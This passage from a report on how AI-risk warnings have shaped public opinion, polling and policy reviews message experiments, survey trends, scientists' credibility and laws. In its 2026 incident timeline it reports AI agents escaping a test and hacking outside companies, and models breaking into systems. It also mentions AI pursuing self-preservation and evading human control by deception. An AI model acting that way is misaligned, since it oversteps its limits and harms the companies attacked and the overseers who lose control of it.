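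### How much a warning changes people's estimates

Campaigners did some of the earliest tests. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed American and Dutch people before and after they saw an article or video about AI. Afterwards, more of them named AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by an advocate, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material. Results like these are easy to get because participants can guess what answer the researcher hopes for.

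Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a live audience that heard a longer argument, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

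The change was smaller than this suggests. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both times chose the same range. Those who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

| Previous familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in points |
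|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their views more because they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they had known before it.

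The larger problem is that there was no control group of people who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, or because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

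The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A randomly chosen audience might be less open to the argument, though its estimates would have more room to rise if they started lower. One advantage of the event over most message experiments is that the audience also heard objections.

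Experts may be harder to persuade. None of the ten at Harvard raised their estimates, although ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, only 10% of those invited, and randomly gave each one of four passages. The passages included a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but too little to show that the passages had an effect. With fewer than 30 people per passage, Field could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi measured.

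Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Perhaps many researchers dismiss arguments they don't know well, in which case it would be worthwhile to explain the ideas to them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

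### Extinction or nearer harms

Believing that AI is dangerous does not necessarily make people do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They give three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
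- They engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

All three come from earlier research on other subjects. The first is the weakest because it relies on terror management theory, the idea that thinking about death makes people defend their existing beliefs more strongly. When 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments for the Many Labs 4 project, they found no such effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues' pooled studies of fear appeals also provide evidence against this effect.

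In a more direct test of their own, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

This method gives a clear ranking, but it doesn't measure how well any message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 21% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 20%. Nearly everyone might still pick the first as more compelling. Participants also only judged the messages, and people are often wrong about what would make them act. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down its average, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs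 but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their stated aim in the paper is to mobilise the public. Their ranking may still be right, but this is a reason to look for a study that randomly assigns participants and measures real behaviour.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran such a test in March 2026. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

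The index compares themes with each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that extinction messages had almost no effect. The post does not report signing rates by theme. In its Manifund funding request, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

The post's writer sees the same pattern in real campaigns. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, and the town's residents were defending their own neighbourhood.

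Even so, extinction came last in both message tests, which used different methods in different countries, so it is probably a weak theme for getting the general public to act. The best theme is less certain. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind environmental harms in the British one.

A campaign that gets more people to act may win a law that leaves the main danger in place, as the nuclear test ban did. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, though the model inside would be just as dangerous. But the forum post argues that a law about a visible harm can later expand, and gives Britain's Online Safety Act as an example. The death of a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram helped bring about the law, which now covers much more than the original problem.

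Some policies may be popular even with people who don't fear extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which Americans gave continuous reactions to a script. Whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, participants supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut a system down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

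The pollsters also wanted participants to take catastrophe seriously, and in the first round they used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the pollsters instead described the hacking incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer found the future dangers implausible.

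The incident was probably more persuasive than the executives, but the focus groups can't establish this because the pollsters recruited new groups, changed other parts of the script and did not assign participants at random. If the result is right, a researcher who explains a real incident may achieve more than one who reports how many experts are worried.

None of these studies properly tests the prediction from Witte's model that frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy. The Engagious script described both the dangers and the measures, but no group heard about the dangers alone.

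### Action and how long the effects last

Researchers can measure action directly by offering participants something real to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that tried to win their support for a real petition. Those who had the conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a comparison group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, not AI risk.

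Participants' attitudes changed much less. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. An experiment that measures only attitudes may therefore miss a sizeable change in what people do. But signing a petition takes only a few seconds. When participants could choose which organisation received some charity money, the conversation raised the share who picked the petition's sponsor by just 6.1 percentage points, even though the choice cost them nothing.

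Climate researchers have run much larger tests. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 31,324 Americans did one of 17 short exercises, such as watching a video about three new climate policies, and then had the chance to take real action. Positive messages did best. But after decades of alarming coverage of climate change, people may already know the threat and lack only a reason for hope. Fewer people know the case that AI could cause extinction, and a positive message alone may not show those who don't know it why they should act.

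Nearly all the AI experiments measure people's attitudes only minutes after a single message, and a week later people may have forgotten it or heard a reply from a company or a sceptic. The best evidence on how long effects last comes from other topics. In 2018 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported experiments in which people read newspaper opinion articles on issues such as taxes and climate policy. The articles changed readers' views considerably. Much of the effect had faded after ten days, but some remained after a month.

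An article by an AI researcher might have a similar effect, and some of the change might last long enough to affect a vote that month. Repeated warnings could maintain the effect or make people tired of the subject. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how many warnings people received and contact them again weeks later.

### When scientists take a position

John Kotcher and colleagues tested in 2017 whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate a policy. They showed each of 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six social media posts by him. People found him about equally credible when he reported a finding, urged action in general or called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants.

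In 2023 Floyd Jiuyun Zhang published an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 2021 Zhang had shown some of about 4,000 Americans a message about *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president, and the rest a message about the journal's new design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, the endorsement message greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and also lowered trust in scientists generally. Trump supporters who read it were also over a third less likely to request *Nature* articles about COVID-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them. The message raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* little or not at all, and it hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

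Both results can be right, because the studies tested different kinds of advocacy. Kotcher's scientist recommended policies on the subject he studied. *Nature* endorsed Trump's opponent in an election, which signaled to Trump's supporters that it opposed them on many other subjects too. *Nature* was also a real institution with a reputation to lose, whereas nobody had a previous opinion of Kotcher's scientist.

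Kotcher and colleagues' main result is an average over all participants, while Zhang looked separately at each candidate's supporters. An average can hide a loss of trust on one side. If trust fell by ten points among half the public and rose by six among the other half, the average would fall by only two.

Later research supports the distinction between advocating a policy and siding with a party. Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate invented academics whose social media posts showed different political leanings. Politically neutral academics were rated the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction. It fell most among people with opposing views. By contrast, a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, found that about half agreed that scientists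 should actively advocate specific policies. Fewer disagreed, and the rest were unsure.

AI researchers can therefore probably support a particular safety rule without losing much trust, though the nuclear example suggests that they may lose some if the remedy is unpopular or unexpected. Endorsing a candidate is riskier, especially if the rule needs votes from both parties.

Neither Kotcher nor Zhang tested a speaker who earns money from the source of the danger, as many AI researchers do. People might trust an employee of an AI company more because the employee knows the technology, or less because the company could benefit from the publicity. Company leaders did not convince the conservatives in the Engagious groups, but distrust of those particular men may be part of the reason. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same warning and randomly attributing it to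 a university professor, a chief executive, a current employee or someone who had resigned.

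## Surveys of concern about AI from 2023 to 2026

Surveys can show whether a country became more worried after a warning only if pollsters repeat the same question. In surveys that did, Americans were about as worried about extinction from AI in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. General unease about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed high.

### Questions repeated in the same words

According to Our World in Data, comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults this question on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter asking for a pause. Later polls had 1,000 to 2,000 respondents.

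| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Most prominent warning since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter, March 2023 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | None on that scale |
| March 2025 | 37% | None on that scale |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, April 2025 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 |

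The smaller polls have margins of error of up to about four points, so the last total, from YouGov (2026), is not measurably different from the first. The low of 36%, which MarketingProfs reported, is too far below the first figure to be due to chance.

The extinction statement did not produce a lasting increase in concern, which was slightly lower six months after the statement than before it. The pause letter may have raised concern for a while, since the first poll came soon after it and concern later fell. But YouGov had not asked the question before the letter, so the fall could also mean that people were getting used to chatbots. YouGov found that much of the recovery came between March and June 2025, before the statement on superintelligence.

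The first poll might have exaggerated people's concern, because they had just answered a question about the pause letter that quoted its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without that question, and again 46% were concerned.

Another weakness is that YouGov draws its respondents from people who sign up to answer surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left out all such polls. As an example of the errors they can produce, Roser cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. This weakness matters less for trends, because if a panel always overstates concern by five points, the changes from year to year are still right.

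Pew has asked its own panel each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages for "more concerned":

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
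| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between the polls of December 2022 and summer 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement and GPT-4 all came out in those months, and many people used a chatbot for the first time, so the timing doesn't show which of these raised concern. Pew's number stayed high in 2024 while YouGov's fell by several points, so fear of extinction probably wasn't what kept people uneasy about AI.

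Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, opposite changes that the average does not show.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pew's latest poll ended on 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its hacking incident, the AI companies' employees published their letter and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Several pollsters then asked about AI within a few weeks:

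- Politico, published 16 September: Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.
- CBS News, published 18 September: According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.
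- The Economist and YouGov, 18–21 September: In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.
- Quinnipiac University, published 30 September: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.
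- AP-NORC, published 8 October: 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- Ipsos, 9–13 October: 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", as Roser reports.

The YouGov and Ipsos interviews all took place after the resignation, and Quinnipiac's almost certainly did. Politico and CBS published their polls within ten days of it, so some of their respondents may have answered before hearing the news.

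Most of these numbers have no earlier poll to compare with, so they can't show whether fear has grown. The best comparison is a question Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the hacking incidents, the letter and the resignation, 53% did. The summer's events therefore had no visible effect on that opinion. They could still have made people more afraid of extinction, which the question didn't measure.

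The public does not seem to dismiss the warnings as advertising. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. Yet 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll they had little or no trust in those leaders. People may find a warning credible when it appears to go against the speaker's interests, even if they distrust the speaker.

### How wording changes the answer

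In spring 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. That September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Some of the increase may be real, but some may come from the difference in wording, because a person can worry that AI could threaten human survival without worrying that it will end it.

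YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while about 2% gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Among people with an opinion, 54% were concerned in the first poll and 74% in the second, so unsure answers account for about 8 points of the 28-point gap. The rest is some mixture of wording, the type of poll and a real change.

Offering a middle option can change the result just as much. Politico found 48% in favour of pausing development. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Campaigners for a pause could cite the first poll and their opponents the second.

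Naming a danger also makes it seem worse. In April 2023, 43% of respondents told YouGov that they were concerned about the human race ending at all, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending. Similarly, YouGov found in early 2026 that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, and a few weeks later that 45% were concerned about AI doing so.

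A YouGov wording test from April 2023 is also a small experiment on researchers' warnings. YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question did not mention the open letter, 61% when it quoted the signatories' fears, and 60% when it also quoted their critics. With roughly 330 people per version, differences this small could be due to chance. Most people supported a pause whether or not they read that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted one.

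### Concern without priority

Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction rank it among their top issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% put it among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. The other 4% who ranked it that high presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

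The title's "don't care" is too strong, because politicians may have offered these voters no way to act on their fear. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed the companies down. But if hardly any of those supporters vote on the issue, whatever the reason, an elected official loses few votes by ignoring them.

This poll was taken before the hacking incidents and the autumn's news, so AI may have ranked higher by the congressional elections in November. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make people rank it higher. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, compared AI to abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans once it happened.

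People also worry more about other harms from AI than about human extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading faked video and audio, and 45% about AI replacing jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said people using AI to do harm worried them more than AI agents acting on their own, and 33% said the reverse.

### What else could have changed opinion

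Fear for jobs has grown more clearly than fear of extinction. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). McClain and Park found a rise from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. Among adults under 30, the rise was from 61% to 73%, and their general concern about AI also grew most. But workers are no more worried about their own jobs than before. About 35% told YouGov in July 2023 that they were concerned about losing work or pay to AI, and 36% did in spring 2026.

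Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI often are more worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries, in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. Yet in June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. Using AI may convince people that it is both useful and powerful.

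Wilkins (2026) reports in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* that opposition to data centres has grown alongside dislike of AI itself. Either could have caused the other. People whose electricity bills rise because of a data centre may turn against AI, and people who already fear AI have another reason to oppose data centres.

The hacking incidents came too late to explain most of these trends. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. OpenAI disclosed its incident in late July, so the incident could have contributed only to the last few weeks of that rise.

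To separate these causes, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after an event. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could do this with its panel. In June and July 2026 it questioned 1,320 adults, including 1,241 it had also interviewed in February and March. In another round, it could repeat the questions and ask people whether they had heard about the resignation or the hacking, how often they used AI, and whether a company was building a data centre nearby.

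If concern rose by eight points among people who had heard about Coxon and by six among everyone else, the resignation would explain at most about two points of the rise, unless the first group passed their worry on to the second. People who follow such news also differ from everyone else in other ways. Pollsters who happened to be interviewing that week could make a cleaner comparison between people reached on 7 September and people reached on 9 September, because nobody chose their interview date knowing that Coxon would resign.

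### What AI researchers think

Researchers' own estimates barely changed during the first large wave of warnings. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, the same as in the 2022 survey. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Respondents disagreed about whether slower AI progress would be better. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

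Researchers typically put the risk at 5%, but they aren't gloomy about AI in general. When Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned about the use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Legislators may therefore hear both that experts are worried about extinction and that they are optimistic about AI, and both reports can be accurate.

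### The party gap

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 polls, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The national figure was the same as in 2023, so Republicans' concern must have fallen while Democrats' rose.

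Concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 2023 to 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, compared with 45% and 44% of conservatives. The gap between the parties is probably smaller than the gap between liberals and conservatives, because many Democrats are not liberals. In YouGov's spring poll, it was four points, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned.

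The warnings of 2026 are unlikely to have caused the reversal, because much of it had happened by 2025. The change of president in January 2025 is a more plausible cause. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart two years later, under an administration that promotes AI and has removed some earlier safety rules. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. If using AI makes people more worried, regular use doesn't explain the gap, because YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal.

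The partisan gap on climate also opened after a period of near agreement, mainly because Democrats became more convinced. But Republicans are much more worried about AI than the comparison with climate suggests. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters. Only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Even if all of them were Republicans, and Republicans made up 30% of the sample, less than a third of Republicans would have opposed the standards.

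The parties differ more about what to do. Politico found that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters thought companies should pause AI development, while 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted them to continue because of the possible benefits. If this gap is mainly a reaction to the current administration, it should narrow or reverse when the other party wins the presidency, whereas the partisan gap on climate change lasted through several changes of president.

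## What governments and companies did after AI researchers' warnings

Six months after the extinction statement of May 2023, Americans were no more worried about AI ending humanity than before it, according to YouGov. In those months, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and the US president signed an executive order on AI. Governments can evidently respond to researchers even when voters have not become more worried.

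We can use process tracing to judge how much the warnings contributed to these decisions and to later ones.

### The 2023 letters and the British summit

Nobody did what the pause letter of March 2023 asked. Google was training its Gemini models by May, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, was setting up his own AI company. But in April, twelve of the European Parliament members most involved in its work on the EU's AI Act replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and called for a world summit on powerful AI.

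The 2023 warnings had their clearest effect in Britain. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, and Sunak announced a summit on 7 June. In a speech in October he quoted the extinction statement and announced a government institute to test AI models.

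Sunak had other reasons too. His government had announced a taskforce on large AI models in March, before the pause letter, partly to help Britain develop its own. He also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit. The three executives he met privately in May also signed the public statement, which makes it harder to separate the statement's effect from the meeting's. But in June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, which later became the safety institute. Hogarth was an investor who had just written an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Without the warnings, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, but it would have focused more on helping industry than on preventing catastrophe.

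At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, including the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments were talking mostly about investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute that month, still exists even though the interest that led to its creation has faded, as Downs's theory predicts.

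### The American executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had needed, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order listed evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities, though it did not mention extinction.

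The letters probably mattered less in the United States than in Britain. Biden's officials had published principles for AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the White House had called in the heads of the leading companies in early May 2023, before the extinction statement. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that faked images and cloned voices had alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about.

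An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so Biden could act within months, but his successor could cancel it just as easily. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### State laws and the EU's AI Act

In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047. The bill, the state's first attempt at such a law, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. Geoffrey Hinton supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did some academics, who feared it would hold back open research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

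Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. A year to the day after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53, and cited their report as its basis. The 2023 warnings therefore influenced the law indirectly, by helping to produce the bill whose veto led to the report. They also influenced it through the promises companies made in Seoul, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish much the same safety plans that companies had voluntarily promised there sixteen months earlier.

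New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* noted that it overlaps with California's transparency rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after insisting on changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

The AI Act has a longer history. EU governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, so ChatGPT and the pause letter at most strengthened them. Of everything that followed the 2023 letters, these measures remain or are about to begin:

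| Measure | Status | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Still testing models | Nothing by law, since they give it access voluntarily |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
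| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under these rules, companies can train more capable models without a government's permission. The American fines are also tiny compared with the companies' wealth. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, about two million times the maximum fine in California. In September 2026, eight months after California's law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations complained to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

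California Governor Newsom recently signed two more AI laws, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the warnings of summer 2026 did not inspire them, though the warnings may have made it easier for Newsom to sign.

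### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The events of 2026 are harder to untangle because the warnings came alongside incidents that were alarming in themselves:

- 7 April: Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- 4 June: Anthropic called for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide.
- June and July: The US government restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
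- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked outside companies. Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models about a week later.
- 28 July: AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier".
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown.

The government's most forceful action came before both the employees' letter and the resignation. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Axios traces the administration's new role as gatekeeper to the disclosure about Mythos in April. That disclosure was a kind of public warning, but it reported what a particular model had already done, so officials could respond without deciding whether AI might one day cause extinction.

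The employees' letter was also not fully independent of the companies. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had already discussed the need for a slowdown with the White House. OpenAI's later support for pacing AI development therefore can't count as a result of the letter.

The letter's signatories did not all want the same thing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the ones he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the option of one. An Anthropic safety researcher, in a thread archived by The Code, wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this had been the letter's intent. Because the request covered both views, people might be unable to tell whether a government had satisfied it or ignored it.

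### Attention after the resignation

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By comparison, Jan Leike's warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Politicians also reacted much faster to Coxon than to the earlier warnings. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

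Leike and Sharma had given much the same warning, so its content can't explain the difference. Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, and by September the public had heard about AI models breaking into real companies. Lichtenberg emphasises a third change, the growing opposition to data centres. Most Americans opposed them by March 2026, and that summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had earlier welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centres.

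Chance may have contributed too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon says he did not expect a big response and thought it showed "the moment being ripe".

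The dates suggest that the resignation prompted the activity in Congress. OpenAI had disclosed its hacking incident seven weeks earlier, but Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found several new bipartisan efforts in the week after Coxon's thread. But Congress is normally away for most of August, so a reaction to the July incidents might have waited until September anyway.

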